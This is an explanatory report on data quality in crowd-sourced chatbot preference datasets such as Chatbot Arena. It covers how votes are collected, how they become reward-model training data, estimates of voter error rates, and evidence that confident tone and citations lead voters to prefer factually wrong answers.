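# Data quality problems in crowd-sourced chatbot preference datasets: factual errors, presentation artefacts and noisy labels

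## How is a crowd-sourced preference dataset made, and what does one vote record?

Each entry in a preference dataset contains a request to a chatbot, two answers, and a record of which answer someone preferred. Developers use these datasets to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score predicting how well people would like it. They then adjust the chatbot, which the field calls the policy, until its answers get high scores. Voters' habits, including bad ones such as favouring long answers or not checking facts, can therefore influence how the chatbot answers.

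In a crowd-sourced preference dataset, the comparisons come from members of the public rather than hired annotators. These people are unpaid and make the comparisons while using the chatbots for their own purposes. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, a website that the research organisation LMSYS opened in April 2023. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

LMSYS built the site to rank models, and that history explains a good deal about the data. A ranking averages over thousands of votes per model, so a careless vote here and there does it little harm. A reward model takes every single vote as an example to learn from. Developers have good reason to train on the data all the same. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from nothing to 70% and saw its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of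 Arena-style prompts, climb from 23.5% to 49.9%. (They read this as a warning about overfitting to Arena's tastes, since the test and the training data come from the same place.)

### One battle

Arena calls each comparison a battle. The page offers no preset questions, so the visitor types a prompt on any subject and in any language. Arena's software picks two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor reads or skims them and then has four buttons to choose from. Two of them pick a winner, one declares a tie, and one rejects both answers as bad. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. A visitor who cannot decide after the first exchange may keep chatting with both models and vote later. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site's own account of its methods, explains that the site asks for a comparison instead of a mark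 out of ten because it would be difficult to hold so many strangers to one grading scale.

Arena doesn't pay or train its voters, and it never asks them to give a reason for a vote. Visitors get free use of some expensive models, and in exchange they accept terms that let Arena publish their conversations and votes. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the newest systems, and they acknowledged that this may skew the sample.

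Anonymity is the main safeguard in the procedure. It keeps a model's reputation out of the vote, but doesn't remove other things that might sway a reader. According to its launch announcement, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS counted only votes cast while the models' names were hidden. Chiang and colleagues also describe a keyword filter that removes conversations containing the name of a model or its maker.

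Arena's software favours pairing models of similar strength, because their order is the least certain and extra votes help most there. This makes sense for a ranking, but it probably means that reward-model training data drawn from the votes contains a larger share of comparisons between answers of nearly equal quality, where visitors have the least basis for choosing.

### What the button press stands for

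Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, give a small model of the decision that separates two judgements packed into one click. Call the quality of the two answers, as the voter perceives it, $q_a$ and $q_b$, and let $r$ be the lowest quality that the voter will accept. The voter presses "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

and otherwise picks the answer with the higher $q$. (The formula leaves ties aside.) So a vote for A is a relative judgement, that A beats B, while a both-bad vote is an absolute one, that neither answer reaches the bar. A tie is different again, since two excellent answers can tie.

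The quality a voter perceives depends on the answer, the task, and how closely the voter reads. A false statement that the voter fails to notice does not count against the answer. People often ask chatbots about things they do not know, so they may judge the truth of a reply poorly even if they know best what they wanted from it.

A vote also doesn't record how strongly the visitor prefers one answer. A visitor who finds A slightly tidier and a visitor who finds B dangerously wrong both cast the same vote for A. In the 1.8 million battles that Chen and colleagues examined, 17.0% of votes were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties, so a little under two thirds of battles had a winner.

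Finally, only one person judges each comparison in almost all cases. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for Arena's 2025 data, notes that prompts almost never recur across different pairs of models. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), a study of how to compare models by type of prompt, finds 128,336 distinct opening prompts among 135,634 votes. With so little repetition, nobody can tell from the data alone whether a second person would have voted the same way.

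### The public releases

The site's operators have published votes in several batches. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) presented the first batch as a free alternative to expensive preference data, citing an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on such data for Llama 2 and had not released the data. LMSYS (2024) released the second batch as training data for a contest, with $100,000 in prizes, to predict which answer visitors would choose. Two larger batches with full text followed, the later one from LMArena in 2025. LMSYS also released a long log of votes without text so that others could reproduce its leaderboard.

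| Release | Period | Votes | Text of prompts and answers | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33K | April to June 2023 | 33,000, on 20 models | Yes | LMSYS |
| 55k | Published May 2024 | Over 55,000 | Yes | LMSYS |
| 100k | June to August 2024 | About 106,000 | Yes | Singh and colleagues |
| 140k | 17 April to 25 July 2025 | 135,634, on 53 models | Yes | LMArena; *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* |
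| Text-free log | 24 April 2023 to 14 August 2024 | 1,799,991 | No | Chen and colleagues |

The names of the releases give only their approximate sizes, and these sizes should not be added together, because the log covers the same months as the 33K and 100k batches. The log has a scrambled identifier for each voter, derived from the network address, along with the time, the language, the lengths of the prompt and answers, and tags for the kind of prompt. A researcher can use the log to follow the same voter over months, but cannot see what that voter was reading, so questions about the wording of prompts and answers require the text releases.

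Each row of the 140k release records one vote. It gives the two models (`model_a` and `model_b`) and the result (`winner`), which is `model_a`, `model_b`, `tie` or `both_bad`. Two fields hold the conversation with each model, and a third, `full_conversation`, adds whatever came before. The metadata include counts of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and of formatting marks such as headings and lists. Other tags show whether the prompt involves code, mathematics, creative writing, detailed instructions or unusual difficulty. Each row also has its own number and a session number. An `evaluation_order` field is included because visitors to the newer interface can vote more than once in a continuing conversation, though about 70% of votes are the first in their session. LMArena's list of key fields has no voter identifier, although the 33K release had one, and no field for the voter's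 reason or expertise.

### How hired annotators differ

Crowd-sourcing differs from paid labelling first in the number of people involved. Chiang and colleagues compared their Arena data, as it stood in January 2024, with the HH dataset of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. HH had 338,704 conversations from 143 people, about 2,400 each, while Arena had 243,329 from 90,051 people, fewer than three each. In a dataset like HH, one labeller's quirks can affect thousands of entries, but the organiser can instruct and replace labellers. Arena's organisers get a far wider range of people and requests, but have hardly any control over how a given visitor reads the responses.

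Datasets also differ in their annotators' expertise and in how many people judge each comparison. HelpSteer3, which includes entries on science and coding, used annotators with a relevant degree or experience in software engineering, who gave each comparison a preference score. Alongside the 33K release, LMSYS published a smaller set of 3,300 judgements on answers to 80 fixed questions, mostly by graduate students who knew the subject. Several of them sometimes judged the same comparison, so *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) could take a majority vote, which left 2,396 comparisons. Arena's data rarely allow a majority vote. However, the smaller set's 80 questions cover very little of what people ask chatbots.

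### From votes to a reward model

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) show a typical conversion of votes into pairs in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They took the 100k and 140k releases, kept only conversations with a single exchange, and dropped every vote without a winner. That left 155,577 pairs, about 64% of the rows.

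The discarded third of votes is not a random sample. It includes the both-bad votes, the only ones in which a visitor states outright that an answer was unacceptable. These are dropped because every comparison in the format must have a winner. Researchers with other aims treat them differently. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* keeps both-bad votes as a separate category, while Stanford AIMS Lab gives them the same score as a loss.

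Nearly all the training that follows rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. It assumes that each competitor has a single score $s$ and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Arena fits one score to each model and ranks the models by it. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds that one model beats another equals the difference between their scores. Equal scores therefore give each model a 50% chance of winning, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring model a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

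A reward model uses the same formula with answers as the competitors. Driss and colleagues start from a small language model, remove the final layer that would normally choose the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number, $r$. For each pair they compute the loss, a penalty that training tries to make small:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

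If a reward model gives one answer a score of 2 and the other a 1, it predicts that the first will win with probability 0.73. If the visitor chose the first, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the visitor chose the second, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the two scores towards each other. The size of the push is one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded outcome, so it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The formula doesn't distinguish mistaken votes from deliberate ones, so if the visitor chose the second answer by pressing the wrong button, that vote pushes the scores almost three times as hard as a correct one would have. The standard loss also counts every pair equally, whereas Driss and colleagues propose learning a separate weight for each.

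The formula has two limits. First, adding 10 to every score leaves its predictions unchanged, so a reward model learns which of two answers is better but not whether either is good enough. The both-bad votes might have supplied a threshold for that. Second, one score per answer cannot represent a cycle, in which the crowd prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* makes this objection to score-based rankings of models, and the objection applies equally to answers when voters want different things.

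### Four ways for a label to go wrong

People who work with these data tend to call every unwelcome vote "noise". Driss and colleagues, for instance, list spam, bot-generated responses, inconsistent judgements and subjective preferences together. These affect training differently, so more precise terms are useful. Here, the correct label for a pair means the one that a careful and well-informed reader of both answers would give.

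Random label noise means that every label has the same chance of being flipped, whatever the answers contain. An accidental click on the wrong button is an example. In example-dependent noise, the chance of a mistake varies from pair to pair, and is higher when, for instance, the two answers are nearly equal or judging them would take ten minutes with a reference book. These mistakes may still favour either answer.

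Errors are systematic when they tend in the same direction. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 1,000 battles and the longer answer is better in another 1,000. If one label in ten flips at random, 100 are wrong on each side, and longer answers still win 1,000 battles. If voters make the same 200 mistakes but always in favour of the longer answer, longer answers win 1,200. The error rate is 10% in both cases, but only in the second would a model trained on the votes learn to favour length, and collecting more votes with the same bias would reinforce that preference.

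The last category is difference in taste. Two careful readers may want different things from a poem or a holiday plan, so no single label is correct. When Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a sample of battles, they attributed most of the disagreement among the students to prompts without a true answer, and most of the extra disagreement with the crowd to voters who slipped or overlooked factual errors. Tastes also differ between groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) split Arena's votes into groups and found that two groups would quite often rank the same two models in opposite orders. The same study uses HUMAINE, a set of 174,000 votes that records each voter's age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation, so researchers can check which groups disagree. The key fields of Arena's 140k release include none of these. In that release, a vote for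 the worse answer looks the same as a vote from unusual taste, and telling them apart requires judging the two answers again.

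## How often do the votes disagree with a careful judge?

One way to find mistaken votes is to have somebody else read the same two answers slowly and see whether they reach the same verdict. LMSYS tried this on a small scale for its 2024 paper on Arena. The researchers took a random sample of 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of the day, faced either Llama-2-13B, a small open model from Meta, or GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model. The judges were graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, whom the paper calls experts. They saw the prompts and answers without the models' names and had instructions to check the answers carefully against outside sources, such as a search engine. Each battle took them three to five minutes on average. (At that pace, one person would need 8,000 to 13,000 hours to re-judge the 155,577 pairs that Driss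 and colleagues drew from Arena's releases.)

LMSYS also had GPT-4 judge the same battles. The table shows how often any two judges picked the same answer.

| Judges compared | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voter and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voter and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| Voter and GPT-4 | 75.6% | 75.6% |
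| Expert 1 and GPT-4 | 81.0% | 76.3% |
| Expert 2 and GPT-4 | 78.5% | 79.3% |

LMSYS took these results as evidence that the votes are of decent quality. It put the voters' extra disagreement with the experts at 5 to 10 percentage points, and blamed this mostly on slips and missed factual errors.

Overlooked errors are a better explanation for the Llama battles than for the GPT-3.5 battles. Against Llama, the experts agreed with each other about 14 points more often than they agreed with the voters. Against GPT-3.5, the difference was only about one point, which leaves little for overlooked errors to explain, and expert 2 agreed with the voters more often than with expert 1.

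### From agreement to an error rate

If a voter and an expert disagree on a quarter of battles, it doesn't follow that the voter is wrong on a quarter of them, because the expert makes mistakes too. Let $c$ be the chance that a voter from the crowd picks the worse answer, and $e$ the chance that an expert does. With only two answers to choose from, the two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

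$$\text{agreement} = (1-c)(1-e) + ce$$

This assumes that their mistakes are independent, so that an expert's mistake on a battle doesn't make the voter's any more likely. It also assumes that the mistakes are symmetric, so that each person errs equally often whichever model gave the better answer. The formula is easier to solve when rearranged:

$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (1-2c)(1-2e)$$

If the two experts were equally reliable on the Llama battles, their 89.8% agreement would imply $(1-2e)^2 = 0.796$, where $e$ is each expert's error rate. This gives $e = 0.054$, or about one wrong judgement in 19 battles. The voters agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time on average, so their error rate $c$ satisfies $(1-2c) \times 0.892 = 0.506$, which gives $c = 0.22$. The same calculation for the GPT-3.5 battles gives error rates of 12% for the experts and 13% for the voters.

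The experts need not be equally reliable, though, and three agreement rates are enough to solve for three separate error rates. The voters' rates stay at 22% in the Llama battles and 13% in the GPT-3.5 battles. Expert 1's are 10% and 17%, and expert 2's are 1% and 5%. Expert 1, a graduate student with a search engine, therefore has a higher estimated error rate in the GPT-3.5 battles than the average visitor, probably because many of the estimated errors were differences in taste, which the formula can't tell apart from mistakes.

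The samples are also small. LMSYS does not say clearly whether it used 160 battles in all or 160 for each pairing, but the win rates in the paper suggest 160 each. Every rate matches a whole number of wins out of 160 (89.4%, for example, is 143 wins), while several match no whole number out of 80. Even with 160 battles, an agreement rate near 75% has a margin of about seven points either way, so the estimates of 22% and 13% are too uncertain to show that voters judged one pairing more accurately than the other.

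### When the assumptions fail

The independence assumption fails when the same feature of an answer misleads both people. A voter and an expert may both be swayed by a confident tone, or both accept a false statement that a quick search doesn't expose. They then agree on the worse answer, and the formula counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Independence also fails if mistakes cluster in difficult battles. Suppose nobody misjudges the easiest 60% of battles, but on the other 40%, experts err 25% of the time and voters err 40% of the time. The voters' true error rate across all battles is then 16%. Experts would agree with each other on 85% of battles and with the voters on 82%, and from those two figures the formula would give a voter error rate of 12%. Such clustering is almost certain in practice, since some pairs of answers are much harder to judge than others.

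Differences in taste, on the other hand, raise the estimate of voter error, because the formula counts each one as somebody's mistake. LMSYS believed that such differences caused most of the disagreement between the experts. If so, they must also account for some of the estimated voter error.

The win rates give a rough check on whether voters' mistakes were even-handed, meaning equally likely whichever model deserved to win. If the mistakes were even-handed and independent, the error rates calculated above imply that voters should have chosen GPT-4-Turbo in about 74% of its battles with Llama and 85% of its battles with GPT-3.5. They chose it more often than that against Llama (81%) and less often against GPT-3.5 (76%). Chance could explain part of this in samples of 160, but it would be unwise to assume that the mistakes were independent and even-handed.

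The 13% to 22% range may also not hold for Arena as a whole, because GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than either opponent and people find it easier to judge between unequal models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's for many pairs of models, and found that agreement rose from about 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Since Arena favours close pairings, a typical vote in the released data probably has a higher chance of being wrong than one in LMSYS's sample.

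### What happens to ties

Counting ties differently can change an agreement rate more than choosing a different judge. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge about 3,000 Arena battles twice each, swapping the order of the answers, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. GPT-4 and the voters agreed on 64% of battles when ties counted as a third outcome. After the researchers excluded every battle that GPT-4 or the voter had scored as a tie, the two agreed on 87% of the remaining battles.

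The two figures describe the same votes. The dropped battles made up more than a third of the sample, and GPT-4 and the voters agreed on only about a quarter of them. Settling each tie with a coin flip instead would have put overall agreement at around 73%. A judge looks more reliable when it can decline to choose between close answers than when it has to name a winner.

Human experts show the same pattern. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people for MT-bench, LMSYS's set of 80 fixed questions. On the opening question of each conversation, two of them agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without. LMSYS does not explain in its main text how the 2024 expert check handled ties, but the experts in that check agreed with each other on 79% to 90% of battles, which is much closer to 81% than to 63%. The error rates above therefore probably apply to votes that name a winner, which are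 the relevant ones for reward-model training because they become preference pairs.

Zheng and colleagues also found that careful judges are sometimes willing to change their minds. When a labeller's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the labeller GPT-4's judgement. The labellers considered it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some had presumably missed something, while others may have found GPT-4 persuasive. Either way, an expert's first verdict is an unreliable standard for deciding that a voter was wrong, at least when the expert has read the answers only once.

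### A language model as the judge

Language models can re-judge far more battles than graduate students can. Driss and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, all 155,577 of their pairs and asked which answer better satisfied the user's intent. The prompt told it to take the user's perspective and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and, where applicable, creativity. Gemini had to choose A or B, and its choice matched the visitor's vote 68.1% of the time. It chose the other answer on nearly 50,000 pairs.

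Gemini's figure is well below the 87% that GPT-4 reached in 2023. This doesn't show that Gemini is a worse judge, because GPT-4's figure excludes battles in which it didn't pick a winner, while Gemini's includes every close battle that a visitor decided. The 75.6% in LMSYS's expert check comes from unequal pairings. Arena's pairings are usually closer, and a visitor choosing between two good answers may have a preference that an outsider couldn't guess from the prompt.

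Applying the formula to 68.1% gives one equation with two unknowns, the voters' error rate and Gemini's. If Gemini never made a mistake, the voters would be wrong on 32% of pairs. If Gemini and the voters were equally reliable, each would be wrong on 20%. If the voters were wrong on 22%, as in the Llama battles, Gemini would be wrong on about 18%. All three cases fit the data, and the problems of independence and taste apply to each. Gemini may well share some of the voters' habits, since developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences.

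Driss and colleagues call the 68.1% Gemini's "accuracy" because they measure its labels against the human votes, so every disagreement counts as a mistake by Gemini. That makes sense for somebody who wants to predict what visitors will choose, but a researcher looking for factual errors might count the same disagreements as mistakes by the voters.

### The claim that half the votes are wrong

Surge AI does assign the blame to the voters. The company states that it analysed 500 votes from Arena's leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. Its post describes two battles in which an answer with a plain mistake won, but it doesn't explain who judged the 500 votes, how Surge selected them, or what it did with ties. Surge sells human annotation, so it profits if AI developers lose faith in free votes. (LMSYS had an interest too, since it was checking the quality of its own site.)

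If all 500 votes named a winner and Surge's judges also had to name one, a 52% disagreement rate would mean the voters did no better than coin tosses, which would disagree with the judges about half the time. LMSYS's data make this hard to believe of Arena as a whole, because its voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81% of battles and the experts mostly agreed with them.

Ties make the claim easier to believe. A little over a third of Arena's votes are ties or both-bad votes, and a judge who calls a battle a tie counts as disagreeing with a voter who saw a slight difference. When ties counted, Zheng and colleagues' labellers disagreed with each other on 37% of opening questions. The choice of prompts also matters. A sample weighted towards questions with checkable answers would contain more battles in which a fact-checker could show that the voter was wrong, and fewer that depended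 only on taste. With strict rules on ties and such a sample, Surge's judges could disagree with 52% of votes even if the voters were not especially careless.

Voters may often reward false answers, as Surge claims, but its 52% disagreement rate can't establish how often without a sampling method, a rule for ties or a second judge. If two people at Surge had judged the same votes separately, their disagreement with each other would have shown how much of the 52% was due to the difficulty of the task.

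### Noise rates estimated by software

Some researchers estimate the share of bad labels without asking anybody to judge the answers again. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, applied a program called Cleanlab to five well-known preference datasets, none of them from Arena. In outline, Cleanlab works from the predictions of a model that has learned the labels of similar entries. It flags an entry when the model confidently expects a different label from the recorded one. The estimated noise rate is the number of flagged entries divided by the total. (Cleaning a dataset with a committee of reward models rests on a similar idea.)

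| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Entries | Flagged | Estimated noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues present the flags as signs of potential noise and describe no human check of the flagged entries. A flag can also mean that the model failed to learn what the annotators had in mind. The flags therefore don't show that the annotators of SHP, which draws on Reddit users' votes on comments, got nearly half their labels wrong, or that HelpSteer's got almost everything right.

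The type of label may explain much of the difference. The three datasets with low estimates contain ratings, such as a helpfulness score from 0 to 4, while SHP and Anthropic's HH-RLHF contain comparisons. Pan and colleagues' method looks at one answer at a time. If they handled the comparisons in this way too, the labels would look inconsistent even if every annotator had been careful. Annotators would prefer a middling answer to a poor one but not to a good one, so a program given only the middling answer cannot predict its label. The number of HH-RLHF entries suggests that they did handle the comparisons this way, since it is twice the number of pairs in that dataset's training portion.

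Pan and colleagues' own experiments are also in tension with a literal reading of the table. To test their training method, they treated the original labels in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as correct and flipped between 5% and 20% of them at random. They left the test-set labels unchanged and judged the results against them. This is a reasonable way to compare training methods, but it assumes that the existing labels are good enough to measure against.

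A low estimate doesn't guarantee good labels either. Software like Cleanlab looks for labels that don't fit the pattern of the rest. If annotators reliably preferred the longer answer even when the shorter one was correct, the model would learn that pattern, and Cleanlab would flag few labels. It might even flag some correct ones, because an annotator who noticed the error and chose the shorter answer would be the exception.

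## Why do factually wrong answers win votes?

Surge AI backs its complaint about Arena's voters with a battle about cake pans. The winning answer treated a 9-inch round pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, while the losing answer correctly explained that they differ in volume. The round pan covers about 64 square inches ($\pi \times 4.5^2$) and the rectangular one covers 117. If the pans are equally deep, a recipe for the rectangular pan would make almost twice as much batter as the round one could hold.

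In Surge's other example, about *The Wizard of Oz*, the visitor preferred an answer that wrongly said Dorothy speaks a particular line when she first sees the Emerald City. The losing answer correctly placed the line at her arrival in Oz.

Surge chose both battles to make a case against Arena, so they show that such votes occur but not how often. Surge attributes the cake-pan vote to the winning answer's more confident look, but this is a guess, since Arena doesn't ask voters for their reasons. A voter may pick a false answer because they missed the error, which is clearly a mistake, or because they noticed it and still found the answer more useful, which may not be.

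### Voters who can't tell and don't check

Visitors often can't judge the answers to their own questions. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, the blogger Goedecke describes asking Arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India. He got two long, detailed answers that broadly agreed but stressed different motives, and he couldn't tell which emphasis was right. A visitor in that position can still vote, but will probably choose based on something other than historical accuracy, such as how clearly each answer is organised.

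Looking things up would help, but it takes time. LMSYS's graduate students needed several minutes per battle. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked chatbot conversations for errors and allowed themselves up to 30 minutes per claim. Arena doesn't reward visitors for checking. A careful vote counts the same as a hasty one, and nobody tells visitors afterwards which answer was correct. Visitors who need the right answer have a reason to check, but they can do it after voting, or not vote at all.

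Seeing two answers side by side gives some protection. If they contradict each other, as they did for the cake-pan visitor, the visitor knows that at least one is wrong. But the visitor still can't tell which one to believe, and there is no contradiction if both models make the same mistake or only one mentions the fact.

Paying people to look for errors doesn't solve the problem either. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hired crowdworkers to mark errors in chatbot answers and told them to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but the workers missed most of the factual errors. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read the prompt and both answers and look for at least seven kinds of error.

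### Confidence mistaken for knowledge

Hosking and his co-authors wanted to know whether an assertive tone makes errors harder to notice. They asked five language models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For most answers, they added one of four hidden instructions: to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", to write authoritatively and persuasively, to use simple language, as if to a child, or to use complex and technical language. This produced 1,500 answers, about 300 for each instruction and 300 with none.

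Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they were. The last group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers themselves checked 300 of the answers for each type of error. The table leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers to 24% under the cautious instruction.

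| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers marked errors most often in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. They marked errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious answers, 21% in answers with no added instruction, and only 9% in assertive ones. These percentages may overstate how many errors the crowdworkers caught, since some of those they marked may not have been errors. Complexity made much less difference. The crowdworkers marked errors at about the same rate in simple and complex language, although the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex answers.

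The researchers' figures come from small samples. Their percentages are consistent with 12 errors in 59 answers with no added instruction, 6 in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The difference between cautious and assertive answers could well be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that assertive answers contain more errors. The crowdworkers' drop from 7.1% to 2.2% is harder to attribute to chance because it comes from several times as many answers. The crowdworkers reported fewer errors in assertive answers, but the researchers' check gives no sign that those answers contained fewer.

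A lack of knowledge can't fully explain this, because the crowdworkers also missed errors they could have checked against the text on their screens. They looked for places where an answer misrepresented the request, such as by misreporting the news article it was meant to summarise. They marked such errors in only 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers marked them in 19.3%. For cautious answers, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%. An assertive tone probably makes people read less suspiciously, even when the evidence is in front of them.

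An earlier experiment in the same study suggests that people also give little weight to factual errors unless they are asked to look for them. One group marked errors in 900 answers, and another scored the same answers for overall quality by whatever standards they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while a factual error lowered it far less. The scorers may not have noticed the errors the first group marked. When the first group also scored the answers for quality, their scores were more closely related to the errors. Arena's visitors are more like the second group, since they have no checklist of errors to look for.

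Crowdworkers' general impression of an answer also affected how many factual errors they marked. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge the facts independently of the prompt. A good impression may well have the opposite effect and make crowdworkers less likely to notice errors.

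The study is limited as evidence about Arena today because its models date from 2023 or earlier, the researchers did the expert checking themselves, and the crowdworkers judged answers to other people's prompts. Later work supports part of the finding. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reviews research which found that English-language models were less accurate when they expressed certainty, yet users preferred more certain answers. It also cites a study in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased people's trust, so modest hedging may not always lose votes. The cautious answers in the 2023 experiment hedged much more heavily, because the researchers instructed the model to write as if the topic were unfamiliar.

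### Errors that look right

A false answer can win without an advantage in tone. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) largely removed differences in tone in a test they report in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answer each of 100 factual questions twice. They then planted one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, in one answer from each pair and tried to leave the style unchanged. They corrected any obvious mistakes they noticed in the other answer. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer correctly gives the tower eight storeys and the other gives it nine.

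Three annotators without special expertise judged every pair. On average, they preferred the more accurate answer in about 63% of judgements, preferred the answer with the planted errors in about 19%, and called a tie in 18%. Excluding ties, they chose the more accurate answer 76.8% of the time.

Some annotators must have chosen the right answer by luck. If those who noticed an error always chose the other answer, and the rest either declared a tie or guessed with an even chance of being right, then the 19% of judgements that were wrong guesses would be matched by another 19% that were lucky ones. That would leave about 44% in which the annotator spotted an error. This estimate is rough, because an annotator might notice a wrong date and still prefer that answer's wording.

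Language models have trouble with these errors too, even though they don't get tired. Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, chose the more accurate answer in 63% of pairs when it was instructed only to pick the better one. This rose to 78% with a more detailed prompt, which included an instruction to write its own answer for comparison.

The planted errors resemble the ones that chatbots make unaided. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale fact-checked a random sample of 50 conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which paid crowdworkers from 75 countries talked with language models and chose between their answers. They identified 12 responses that contained factual claims. Nine had at least one error, and three were entirely accurate. (In two further cases, the model wrongly claimed that it could help with a language-learning task.)

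Most of the errors were plausible. Numbers were slightly off, and some answers credited real authors with books that don't exist. Of the two errors about health, one understated the death rate from pregnancy in the United States and the other attributed a recommended daily sugar limit to the wrong source. Some false statistics had spread so widely that reputable publications such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* repeated them. A voter who checked one of these statistics might find a source that appeared to confirm it.

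In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. This is direct evidence that people sometimes reward the less accurate answer, but two cases are too few to estimate how often. The overall error rate is almost as uncertain. Nine of the 12 responses contained errors, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 95%, and the sample comes from paid crowdworkers, not Arena's visitors.

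The users who made these choices probably did care about the truth. When the PRISM survey asked 1,500 people to describe how a chatbot should behave, 49% asked for truthfulness unprompted, more than asked for anything else. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that users may be making models less truthful without knowing it.

Users' beliefs also matter. In one of the 50 conversations, an expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until it invented something. In another, a user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. More time or a search engine would have made little difference to that user, who didn't trust the sources a fact-checker would use.

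### Citations that don't support the claim

In 2025 Arena's operators added a section for models that search the web and cite their sources with links, which should make answers easier to check. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed 12,652 votes from the section's first seven weeks and found that answers with more citations tended to win.

The researchers then tested whether the content of the cited pages affected votes. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the page cited for it. Gemini labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or irrelevant to it, and human experts validated some of the labels. The researchers added the number of each kind of citation to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes.

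Voters seem to have rewarded citations almost equally whether or not they supported the text. On the study's normalised scale, each unit of advantage in supporting citations multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.34 (coefficient 0.29), compared with 1.31 for irrelevant citations (0.27). This makes sense if few people open the links, because a row of citations makes an answer look checked at a glance.

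Contradicting citations had no statistically significant effect, but an analysis of 800 conversations could easily miss a moderate penalty, particularly if contradictions were rare.

The analysis is also correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Answers with many citations may be more thorough in other ways that readers like. A claim with an irrelevant citation may also be true, so the result shows that voters reward unsupported claims, but not that they reward false ones. Voters also seem to have paid some attention to the sources. Answers that cited Wikipedia were slightly less likely to win once the researchers controlled for the number of citations. One visitor who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet with more recent information to one that cited Wikipedia.

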